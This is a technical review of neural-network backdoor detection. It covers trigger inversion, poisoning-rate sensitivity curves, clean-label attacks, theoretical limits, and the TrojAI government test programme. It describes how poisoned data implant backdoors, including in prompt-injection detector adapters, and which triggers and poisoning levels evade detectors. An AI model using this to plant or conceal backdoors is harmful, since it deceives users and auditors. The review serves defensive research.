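A deep network does not separate so neatly, so the practical version uses a penalty. For each class, the defender uses ten clean images to learn which features in the last convolutional layer the network needs to recognise them. The search then penalises each candidate in proportion to how closely it resembles those features. The penalty can be added to other detectors, and it improved most results for the two others that Yang and colleagues tried.

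The gains on patch attacks are large, and the false alarm rate fell from 14% to 4%. The modified MMBD still missed the warping backdoor in 80% of runs. On two other image datasets, it flagged clean models in 14% and 12% of runs. These percentages come from 50 runs on ten models, so they are weak evidence of how often the detector would flag a new clean model. Yang and colleagues' chosen settings also gave the best or nearly the best results in their comparison of alternatives, and the matching figures suggest that they ran this comparison on the same models as the main results.

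Some of their attacks were harder to detect but no weaker. They designed a variant of the one-class patch attack that uses additional poisoned images. As the total rose from 50 to 200, attack success stayed between 87% and 94%, but the share of runs in which the modified MMBD detected the backdoor fell from 96% to 46%. They also tested attacks designed to defeat the modified MMBD, which detected them in at least 90% of runs. It did worse against two older attacks that hide the backdoor in the network's internal representations, with detection rates of 40% and 60%, compared with 0% and 4% for plain MMBD.

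### From zero to fifty poisoned examples

All the backdoors in those retests worked, but at lower poisoning strengths the attack itself fails. Lelle trained adapters to spot prompt injections, with up to 50 poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked in some adapters and failed in others.

Lelle's main detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts, runs the adapter on them, and records how often the adapter lets the prompts through. The score is the rate for the most effective phrase minus the average for all 21. In a clean adapter no phrase helps much, so the score is close to zero. The last column of the table gives the score after Lelle removed every phrase related to the trigger.

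| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Score, trigger among the phrases | Score, no related phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The adapter trained with five poisoned examples scored the same as the clean one when the trigger was among the phrases. That result is correct because the trigger got none of the 60 malicious prompts through, and counting it as a miss would understate the detector's sensitivity. However, zero successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a trigger that works up to about 5% of the time.

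Five poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor. The 58% attack success reported earlier for the larger base model was the highest of three runs that differed only in the random seed. The other two gave 3% and 15%. The detector scored the 58% adapter at 0.38, far above the clean adapters, so it detected the backdoor in that run.

The third column is a best case, because a real defender would not know the trigger. Where the trigger is the most effective phrase, the score is the attack success rate minus an average, so a higher success rate raises it. The score dips slightly between 25 and 50 examples because the stronger backdoor responds to more of the phrases, which raises the average. Removing only the exact trigger made almost no difference, because five of the other phrases cite internet standards from the same numbered series as the trigger and also set off the backdoor.

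Removing all six phrases gave the weaker scores in the last column. Lelle also tried this on 30 adapters, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. With a threshold just high enough to pass four clean adapters, the detector flagged 25 of the 30, or 83%. It caught 10 of the 15 adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples and all 15 with 20 or more. The 83% is an average over the numbers of poisoned examples that Lelle included, and a different selection could have produced anything from 67% to 100%.

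A strong attack can also get a low score. Lelle repeated the test with a trigger made mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67% to 90% of malicious prompts, depending on the seed. Without related phrases, the three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one scored 0.029.

### More poison can defeat a filter

A stronger attack is sometimes harder to stop than the weakest attack that works. Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences at several poisoning rates and measured how often the backdoor still worked afterwards, averaged over attacks and network designs. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, for Spectral Signatures and for Trap and Replace, a defence that tries to confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network. The third column is calculated for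 an attack that relabels images from other classes as one target class.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Poison in the target class | Attack success after Spectral Signatures | Attack success after Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 33% | 41.4% | 26.7% |
| 1% | 500 | 50% | 63.5% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 83% | 79.6% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 95% | 95.3% | 17.5% |

The third column may explain why Spectral Signatures did worse. The filter relies on poison being a minority of a class, but a clean CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, so at a poisoning rate of 1%, half of the target class is poisoned. At higher rates, the clean images become the outliers, and the filter is likely to delete them and keep the poison.

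Some of the rise in attack success probably comes from the attacks themselves. Abad and colleagues report undefended attack success only as an average over poisoning rates. The patch attack averaged at least 97% on every network, but the warping attack averaged only 34% to 48%, so it had room to improve as the rate went up. The mix of attacks also changes, because one of the five is a clean-label attack that cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, the size of a whole class. The experiment measured attack success after filtering, not the share of poison detected, so it cannot separate a worse filter from a better attack.

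These problems make the results for Trap and Replace more striking, because attack success after that defence fell as the poisoning rate rose. Most of the fall came between 0.5% and 1%, where the results could still include the clean-label attack. But the networks it produced were only 48% to 55% accurate, so it was not a good defence at any poisoning rate.

### Detectors built for reliable backdoors

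TrojAI, a US government programme that tested backdoor detectors, accepted poisoned models into its official tests only if the trigger worked reliably. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results of running the detectors on models that failed this requirement. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

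One test used models that answer questions about a text. The official test required backdoored models to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, based on how closely their answers matched the attacker's. The models with less reliable backdoors did almost as well as the official ones on ordinary questions, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and on the official test's clean models. The median loss in AUROC was less than 0.05. Using the same clean models in both comparisons was a good choice because any loss must come from the backdoored models.

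The results for large language models were much less reassuring. To qualify for that official test, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time. The researchers found 12 models in which no trigger met this threshold and ran the best detector from each team on them. The four leading detectors had reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the official test, but their scores on these 12 models varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models allow only a rough estimate, and even a trigger that works 94% of the time would have counted as unreliable here. Even so, the perfect scores on reliable backdoors clearly did not carry over to these models.

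Another experiment in the report makes it harder to attribute such losses to attack success alone. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise inputs that set off a backdoor. Across all the backdoors, the probes' best AUROC had a correlation of 0.82 with attack success. But the correlation was 0.48 among backdoors where the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger, and −0.20 among those where it could come at any later point. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.998 on the first kind and 0.865 on the second, so the kind of backdoor accounts for most of the overall correlation.

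### Drawing a sensitivity curve

Because the kind of attack matters so much, a sensitivity curve should cover one attack on one type of model and vary only the amount of poison. The horizontal axis should show the number of poisoned samples, with the poisoning rate alongside. A logarithmic scale helps, since the numbers in this section range from 5 to 10,000. The vertical axis should show the true positive rate at a threshold that the evaluators fixed in advance on separate clean material. The plot should also show the attack success rate without any defense.

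The curve needs a point at zero poison, which gives the false positive rate. For UNICORN and the patch attack, the curve would start at 48% with no poisoned images and be at 54% with 50. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because a detection in the retests counted only if UNICORN named the right target class, while a false alarm could name any class. Evaluators should plot the share of models flagged for any reason and separately report how often the detector names the target correctly.

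The curve should also extend down to a strength at which the attack fails, so that readers can tell whether the detector stops working before the attack does. The dangerous range for a defender is where the attack works but the detector does not. In Lelle's test without related phrases, some adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples were in that range. For filters that compare samples within a class, the curve should extend up until poison makes up more than half of the target class.

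Evaluators need to train several models at each poisoning strength, especially near the strength where the attack begins to work. At 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's three adapters had an average attack success rate of 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Abad and colleagues repeated a patch attack ten times at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and attack success varied considerably under more than half of the defences. If evaluators of a model detector can test only one strength, they should follow Yang and colleagues and use the lowest one at which the attack still works reliably.

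## Clean-label poisoning and the assumptions every detector needs

A sensitivity curve covers one kind of attack, and a detector with a good curve may miss another kind at every poisoning rate. Such detectors often miss clean-label poisoning because it leaves no wrong labels to find. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, adds that attackers craft these examples to lie close to ordinary members of the class, which also defeats plain spectral filters. Still, some defences have detected older clean-label attacks at very high rates.

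Some developers of detectors leave clean-label poisoning for later. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that read images and text, only suggests extending its method to address it. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) found that their detector failed on a clean-label attack, built three others to fix the problem, and explained why all three failed.

### Reading a small adapter

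Arazzi and Nocera assume an auditor who has a trained image classifier and a small set of clean images, but no training data and no example of the trigger. The auditor wants to know whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class the trigger makes it predict.

For each class, the auditor trains a small adapter on images of that class and measures two quantities from its weights. Energy is the size of the adapter's change relative to the size of the model's own weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the change and those weights, so it is higher when they point in similar directions. The idea is that a model needs only a small, well-aligned change to learn more of what it has already absorbed. A backdoored model has already absorbed a shortcut to the target class, so that class should have low energy and high alignment.

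The auditor converts each measurement to a z-score, its distance from the median class in units of the typical spread, and calculates

score = z(alignment) − z(energy).

The auditor scores each class twice, once with real clean images and once with synthetic images generated from the model itself. If the same class scores highest both times, the auditor names it as the suspect. Otherwise, the auditor lists several candidates.

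Arazzi and Nocera tested the method on three dirty-label attacks, four image datasets and four network designs, with 20% of the training set poisoned. The method ranked the target class first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for MMBD, 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. K-Arm and Neural Cleanse both search for a trigger for each class. Alignment alone ranked the target class first in 67.2% of cases, and energy alone in 73.3%.

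The method was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated for this report, shows results for lists of the same length filled with random classes.

| Poisoning rate | Probes agree | Classes listed, on average | Target on the list | Expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 3.08 | 42% | 31% |
| 5% | 58% | 2.29 | 79% | 23% |
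| 10% | 54% | 2.54 | 83% | 25% |
| 20% | 78% | 1.83 | 96% | 18% |

At 1% the target was on the list for 10 of 24 models, and random lists would have included it for about seven. The difference is too small to count as evidence of detection.

Arazzi and Nocera also ran the method on 48 clean models, and the probes agreed on a suspect in 12 of them, a false alarm rate of 25%. The rate was 42% on datasets with ten classes and 8% on those with more, where two probes are less likely to pick the same class by chance. The 42% is close to the 46% for backdoored CIFAR-10 models at 1% poisoning, so agreement between the probes hardly distinguishes clean models from weakly poisoned ones. Arazzi and Nocera argue that false alarms do little harm because the automatic repair lowered a clean model's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points on average. As with the image filters, this argument does not help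 a user who is judging the supplier.

The results at 20% may also partly reflect class size, since the adapter could be responding to it as well as to the backdoor. In a dataset with ten initially equal classes, relabelling increases the target class to 28% of the data, and Arazzi and Nocera point out that anyone with the training data could find the target by counting labels. A clean model trained with one oversized class would help separate these explanations. Clean-label poisoning does not enlarge the target class, so it removes any help the detector gets from size.

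### Three detectors that failed

The clean-label attack in these tests, Narcissus, uses a faint pattern that covers the whole image. It worked on nearly 100% of triggered images in all four CIFAR-10 networks. The adapter method and MMBD each ranked the target class first in one of the four. K-Arm failed on all four, and Neural Cleanse failed on both networks where Arazzi and Nocera tried it.

The longer candidate lists did better, including the target for three of the four networks. But two of the lists contained four of the ten classes and the other two contained two, and random lists of those lengths would include the target at least three times in about 8% of tries. Arazzi and Nocera then remove the suspected backdoor from each candidate class in turn and keep the candidate whose removal stops the attack. An auditor needs triggered images to see whether the attack has stopped, but they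 assume the auditor has none.

A defender does not know which kind of attack to expect, so a detector for clean-label poisoning also has to work on dirty-label poisoning. Arazzi and Nocera built three detectors meant to handle both.

For each class, the trigger-size detector searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A backdoor should give its target class an unusually small patch. But in the poisoned networks, every class had a patch of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 that worked on about 96% of images. The true target had the sixth-smallest patch of ten in one network and the ninth-smallest in another. Elsewhere, Arazzi and Nocera describe the patches in these networks as large and diffuse, which is hard to reconcile with 50 pixels, but the target does not stand out under either description.

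**Unsigned alignment.** The target class had unusually high alignment in dirty-label attacks but unusually low alignment in the clean-label attack, so the usual score ranked it last there. Its alignment was still the second or third furthest from the median among the ten classes. Arazzi and Nocera therefore ranked classes by absolute distance from the median. The table shows how often the target ranked first and, in brackets, how often it ranked in the top three.

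| Ranking rule | Patch | Blended picture | Warping | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signed score | 86% (100%) | 71% (71%) | 57% (71%) | 0% (0%) |
| Alignment without its sign | 29% (57%) | 14% (71%) | 71% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| Unsigned rule that also uses energy | 43% (86%) | 57% (71%) | 43% (71%) | 50% (50%) |

Unsigned alignment always put the clean-label target in the top three but never first, and it did far worse on two of the three dirty-label attacks. It also gave higher top scores to clean models than to backdoored ones. The dirty-label percentages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven models per attack, so a single model could change a result by 14 percentage points. The losses on the patch and blended attacks are too large to be explained by one model.

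The clean-label signal was also weak. The target's z-score had a magnitude between 0.8 and 1.4, while one class in a clean model reached 2.08 by chance. A score that large is unsurprising with ten classes, because the largest would exceed 1.83 in magnitude half the time if the scores were independent and normally distributed. A random class would also rank in the top three 30% of the time, so the target's high ranking in a few models is little evidence of poisoning.

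**Agreement across probes.** Unlike a chance outlier, a real signal should persist when the auditor generates the synthetic images differently. Arazzi and Nocera tried three generators, and in one network the target's alignment z-scores were −1.02, +0.74 and −0.57. Their average, −0.28, ranked eighth of ten by magnitude. So even the clean-label target's low alignment, which was the reason for ignoring the z-score's sign, was not stable across generators.

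### Signals that point the wrong way

A signed score commits the detector to a direction, such as "poison has high alignment" or "poison has high loss". If the poison lies at the other end of the scale, the detector does worse than guessing. Dropping the sign protects against this, but clean units can then be flagged for scoring at either extreme.

Arazzi and Nocera found a second reversal on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the target class ranked 180th in one network and 132nd in another. The score is designed to flag low energy, but the target's energy was far above the median. They attribute this to the target class having grown to about 21 times its normal size, and to the network being unable to represent such a mixed class compactly. Ignoring the sign of the energy term and using a larger adapter moved the target to first and second place.

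The same change lowered the success rate on the smaller datasets from 86.7% to 78.3%. Arazzi and Nocera say the change is a calibration for one setting, not a universal rule. An auditor would have to choose the right version without knowing the poisoning rate.

The clearest reversal comes from text data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested two existing filters on three poisoned datasets. One flags text with high perplexity. The other fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and flags examples with high loss, which the model still predicts badly.

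| Dataset | AUROC, high perplexity | AUROC, high loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval Sentiment (tweets) | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject (sensitive but harmless requests) | 0.084 | 0.000 |

An AUROC near zero means that almost every poisoned example scored lower than almost every clean one, so the loss separates them nearly perfectly, but the filter flags high loss instead of low. Flagging low loss would change each AUROC to one minus its old value, which gives 0.971 on MMLU and about 1.000 on the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues say only that filtering in the opposite direction "may help".

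Their caution is right, because they would be choosing the direction after seeing which examples were poisoned. Choosing this way always gives an AUROC of at least 0.5. With ten poisoned and ten clean units, a detector that scores at random would average about 0.61 if the better direction were picked afterward. Chance cannot explain values as extreme as 0.000, but the direction might still differ in another setting. Wu and colleagues measured loss after two passes through the poisoned data, when the model had probably learned the poison well. Earlier in training, or with too few poisoned examples for the model to learn from, the poison might still have high loss. A low-loss filter would also be likely to flag easy or repetitive clean examples, and a comparison with an equal number of ordinary clean examples may include few of these.

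A reversed filter becomes credible when its developers fix the direction and threshold, then test both on new attacks, new datasets and a clean control. Flagging both ends of the scale from the start is also legitimate. If the user allows 5% false alarms and splits them equally, the filter flags any example whose loss is lower than that of 97.5% of clean examples or higher than that of 97.5% of them. On the two datasets where the AUROC rounds to 0.000, this filter would have caught at least 98% of the poison, because missing more than 2% would have raised the AUROC above 0.0005. Ignoring the sign would therefore have done almost no harm here, but it ruined the alignment detector, whose signal is weaker.

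### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Every detector has to assume something about how poison differs from clean data, and choosing a direction is one such assumption. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without knowing how the clean data are structured.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. Cats in hats could easily occur in an honest dataset, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. Some features, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet, even act as triggers in models trained on unaltered data. The researchers conclude that the task is ill-defined without an added assumption, and they identify the assumptions that existing defences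 make, often implicitly.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the model | An attacker who knows the defence can keep them together |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger can be a large, natural-looking object such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones | Clean-label examples can help, because their labels are correct |
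| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

The last assumption supports defences with a mathematical guarantee. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one such defence can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping the model accurate.

Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k of its other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

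s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of training examples, when k is a set fraction of that number. They justify this by the attacker's goal. A model does badly on inputs with the trigger when trained on no poisoned examples and well when trained on all of them, so the gain has to be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

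The argument guarantees a large gain at some value of k, but the detector measures the gain at only one particular value. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of each version and checked whether the estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones. In seven versions the AUROC was at least 97%. In the other, which had 5% poisoning, it was 60.9%. Half of the poisoned images were already enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

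The evaluators could diagnose this because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge could choose the wrong subset size and get no warning. As with the Tiny-ImageNet result, the evaluators made the correction after seeing the answer, though here they could also show why the original setting failed.

The method provably finds exactly the poisoned examples if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the strength estimates are accurate enough. The proof concerns an optimisation problem that requires knowing the number of poisoned examples and takes too long to solve exactly. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore used an approximate search, whose AUROC ranged from 74.4% to 95.5%. After they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the difficult version) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85% in all eight versions, close to accuracy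 on clean images.

Four of the eight versions used clean-label attacks. On the hardest of them, accuracy on triggered images was 41.9% without a defence, 51.1% after Activation Clustering and 84.8% after the new method. Spectral Signatures reached 85.6% on the same attack but only 71.9% on another clean-label attack, so "clean-label" is too broad a category to predict which filters will fail.

The strongest-feature assumption applies only to datasets that contain a backdoor. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so deleting the top 10% of images, like the fixed quota in Spectral Signatures, removes data even when none of it is poisoned. The method ranks suspect images, but a user still needs other evidence that the dataset contains a backdoor.

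### Universal detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that detectors need assumptions. In their setting, a training set of N samples is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and the detector must determine which. Clean samples come from one probability distribution. In a poisoned set, each sample has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker's distribution instead. The detector's risk is the probability that it is wrong, so false alarms count as much as misses, and random guessing has a risk of 1/2. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models.

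A universal detector must have low risk against every permitted pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues permit any pair whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample, so a small β makes detection easier.

If there are infinitely many possible samples and the distributions may overlap at all, provably no detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, even if it has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. A detector that has only the trained model and some clean samples has less information, so it cannot do better.

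If the number of possible samples is finite, call it A, the training set has to be very large before a risk of α is possible. When A is large, the minimum is approximately

N ≈ √(β · A · ln(1/(2α))).

For β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the minimum for images the size of CIFAR-10's is about 10^3697 training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples. Even for Adult, a table of census records, the minimum is at least a billion.

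A simple case helps explain the square root. Suppose every possible sample is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poison only from a secret subset containing a fraction β of them. The distributions are far apart, but every poisoned sample is also a plausible clean one. Only repeated samples would reveal the attack, and, as in the birthday problem, these stay rare until the number of samples approaches the square root of the subset's size.

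The theorem covers every attacker's distribution that is far enough from the clean one, including ones that would not help the attacker, whereas a real attacker needs the poison to work. Pichler and colleagues construct working examples in a toy classification problem, where each detector in a simple family misses an attack that changes the classifier's decisions. They do not prove that every detector must miss some effective attack on a realistic model. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against all conceivable poison, but it does not rule out detectors that rely on what poison must do to succeed, such as those based on the strongest-feature assumption.

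The positive result applies to small problems, where there are few enough possible samples that a detector that knows the clean distribution can count how often each one occurs. Even then, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With 100 possible samples, 10% poisoning, β = 0.001 and a risk of 0.1, the formula gives a requirement of about 3.8 million training examples, and at 1% poisoning the requirement is a hundred times larger.

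Pichler and colleagues also link the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data unlike a clean reference set. If that task is learnable for a given family of clean and poisoned distributions, a detector with enough clean samples can come arbitrarily close to one that knows both distributions. This holds only if the family is narrow enough, so the developer has to say which attacks it includes.

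### What the attacker controls

Any such description of attacks must also cover what the attacker controls besides the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

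Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data has less power. The paper considers backdoors whose trigger is a rule, such as "the text contains these three phrases", and assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training then has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

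Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

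The result concerns reconstruction, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs representative triggered examples but may have none before an incident. Kaneko tried to obtain them by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked as well as using true labels when the rule required one or two phrases, but most runs failed when the rule required ten.

The guarantee covers dirty-label backdoors. It excludes poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised against a secret, because information about the rule can then reach the model through the inputs as well as the labels. It may therefore exclude clean-label attacks that rely on carefully altered inputs.

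## TrojAI, a government test programme for backdoor detectors

Every detector depends on assumptions about the attacker, and developers who test their own detectors usually also choose the attacks. One remedy is to have someone else build the backdoored models and keep them hidden. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, did this on a large scale in the TrojAI programme, which it started in 2020. NIST ran the tests with several other laboratories. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

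IARPA focused TrojAI on detectors that examine trained models because organisations often use models whose training data they cannot see. The programme's initial scope excluded the search for poisoned samples, apart from some limited exploration, so its results are not evidence for or against filters such as Spectral Signatures.

### The test design

NIST organised the programme as a series of rounds, each covering one kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that analyse text, detect objects in photographs, steer agents through simulated worlds or recognise malware. The last rounds, in 2024, used large language models. NIST intended the rounds to get harder. In the image rounds, the simplest trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, but others worked only on one class of image or in one part of the picture, and some were colour filters over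 the whole image.

For each round, the testers trained clean and backdoored models and split them into three sets:

- The public training set was for building detectors.
- The hidden test set determined the official scores. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours.
- The hidden holdout set showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that needed few examples. Over the whole programme, the testers released or used 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

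Teams never received the hidden models. They packaged each detector as a software container, which NIST ran on the hidden data before posting the score on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). The container ran in a virtual machine with no network access, so people could not inspect the hidden models by hand and each detector had to work without its developers. For official results, NIST also required software that could retrain the detector on a new collection of models.

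Each detector returned a probability that a model was backdoored. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a backdoored model given probability p and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was about half that, 0.345. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, since a clean model given a probability of 0.99 scores 4.6. Teams spent much time calibrating their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, so NIST eventually made AUROC the main metric.

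A detector can have a near-perfect AUROC and still output inaccurate probabilities. In a 2023 round on simulated agents, six detectors from one team averaged an AUROC of 0.999 but a cross-entropy of 0.448, too high to have met the early target.

Even well-calibrated probabilities would apply only to collections in which about half the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI. Suppose a detector correctly gives a model from such a collection a 90% probability of being backdoored. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, the same evidence would support a probability of about 0.9%.

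### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams relied mainly on two methods. In weight analysis, the detector computes statistics on each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and passes them to a classifier fitted to known clean and backdoored models. This is fast and doesn't involve running the model, but it requires a collection of example models similar to the one under inspection.

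Trigger inversion, the kind of search that Yang and colleagues retested, looks for a small change to the input that produces the output an attacker might want. It takes much more computation, but it can produce a candidate trigger that an analyst can try out.

The table shows AUROCs from several rounds. The second weight analysis column gives the best of seven settings, and the last column gives the best score that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion.

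| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

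The two object detection rounds show that weight analysis depends heavily on uniform models. The 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, while the 2023 round used more designs and more datasets. Between the rounds, the linear classifier's performance fell almost to chance, but trigger inversion's score dropped by only 0.03.

How well weight analysis works also depends on how the model was trained. If developers fine-tune many models from the same starting point, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Models trained from random starting weights are harder to compare because their neurons come in an arbitrary order. On two sets of such models from another competition, the linear classifier had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the weights within each layer raised these to 0.87 and 0.90. But on one network design from TrojAI's September 2022 round,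 sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. A user who does not know how a vendor trained a model cannot tell which version of the detector to use.

Time was the main obstacle for trigger inversion. In the 2022 object detection round, detectors had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. One team narrowed the search to the most promising classes and locations and finished in a few hundred seconds. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for the larger models of later rounds. Their list of trigger inversion results needs some care, because it includes one team's perfect scores on two rounds with simulated agents. That team's published method for agents measures how strongly small changes in the input affect the agent's decisions, and does not search for a trigger.

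The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it usually relies on gradients to guide how the search adjusts the input. Researchers in the programme found that an adaptive attacker who knows this could evade gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

### Overfitting to the public models

Reese and colleagues distinguish overfitted detectors, which have memorised the models they were trained on, from overspecialised ones, which work only on the kind of models in their own round.

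To look for overfitting, the testers ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on all three of its sets: 1,007 public training models, 288 hidden test models and 288 hidden holdout models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and was the team's first to meet the round's target. Several other submissions also scored better on the public models than on the hidden ones, so public scores alone would have overstated how well they worked.

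The testers found no sign that teams had learned the hidden test set by submitting repeatedly, because test scores were not much better than holdout scores. NIST had reached the same conclusion about the first round in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), noting that several teams had also met the target on the holdout set. This comparison could only reveal severe overfitting. With 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of a few hundredths from test to holdout could easily be chance. The language model rounds had no holdout set, so the comparison was not possible for them.

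To check for overspecialisation, the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other two. The most successful team's August detectors worked slightly on December models and poorly on February ones. Some of its December detectors worked on August models, but none did well on February ones. Some of its February detectors did well on August models and moderately well on December ones. Another team's February detectors did well only on February models.

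The successful team's detectors therefore covered more kinds of backdoor as the team saw more of them. But they did better on earlier rounds than on later ones, and a real attacker's backdoor is more like those in a later round. All three rounds used image classifiers, so they differed less from one another than images differ from text.

Software changes can also stop old detectors from working. When the testers tried detectors from earlier rounds on the September 2022 models, the detectors could not load them because a library had changed.

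### Models that detectors misjudge

In a separate analysis, the testers examined which properties of a model made detectors misjudge it. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree (a simple model built from yes-or-no questions) to predict from these properties whether the detector had judged each hidden model correctly. They then measured how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions. Most of the detectors included had an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the results describe where good detectors fail. The table gives some of the larger differences in accuracy, measured at a threshold of 0.5.

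| Round | Property | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition, May 2021 | One type of single-word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Random colour and brightness changes in training | 79% | 95% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Few classes (under about 15) | 76% | 87% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | High precision on clean images | 79% | 90% |
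| Question answering, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa network design | 74% | 88% |

Only backdoored models have triggers, so the 47% in the first row is a true positive rate. Detectors that did well overall missed more than half of the models with that trigger.

Reese and colleagues give an uncertainty of 3.5 percentage points for this figure, which is too small because it assumes that all 768 verdicts were independent. The verdicts came from 16 detectors, built by two teams, that judged the same 48 models. If the detectors had agreed on every model, the uncertainty would be about 14 points. The gap between the figure and 90% is still too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences in the analysis may be.

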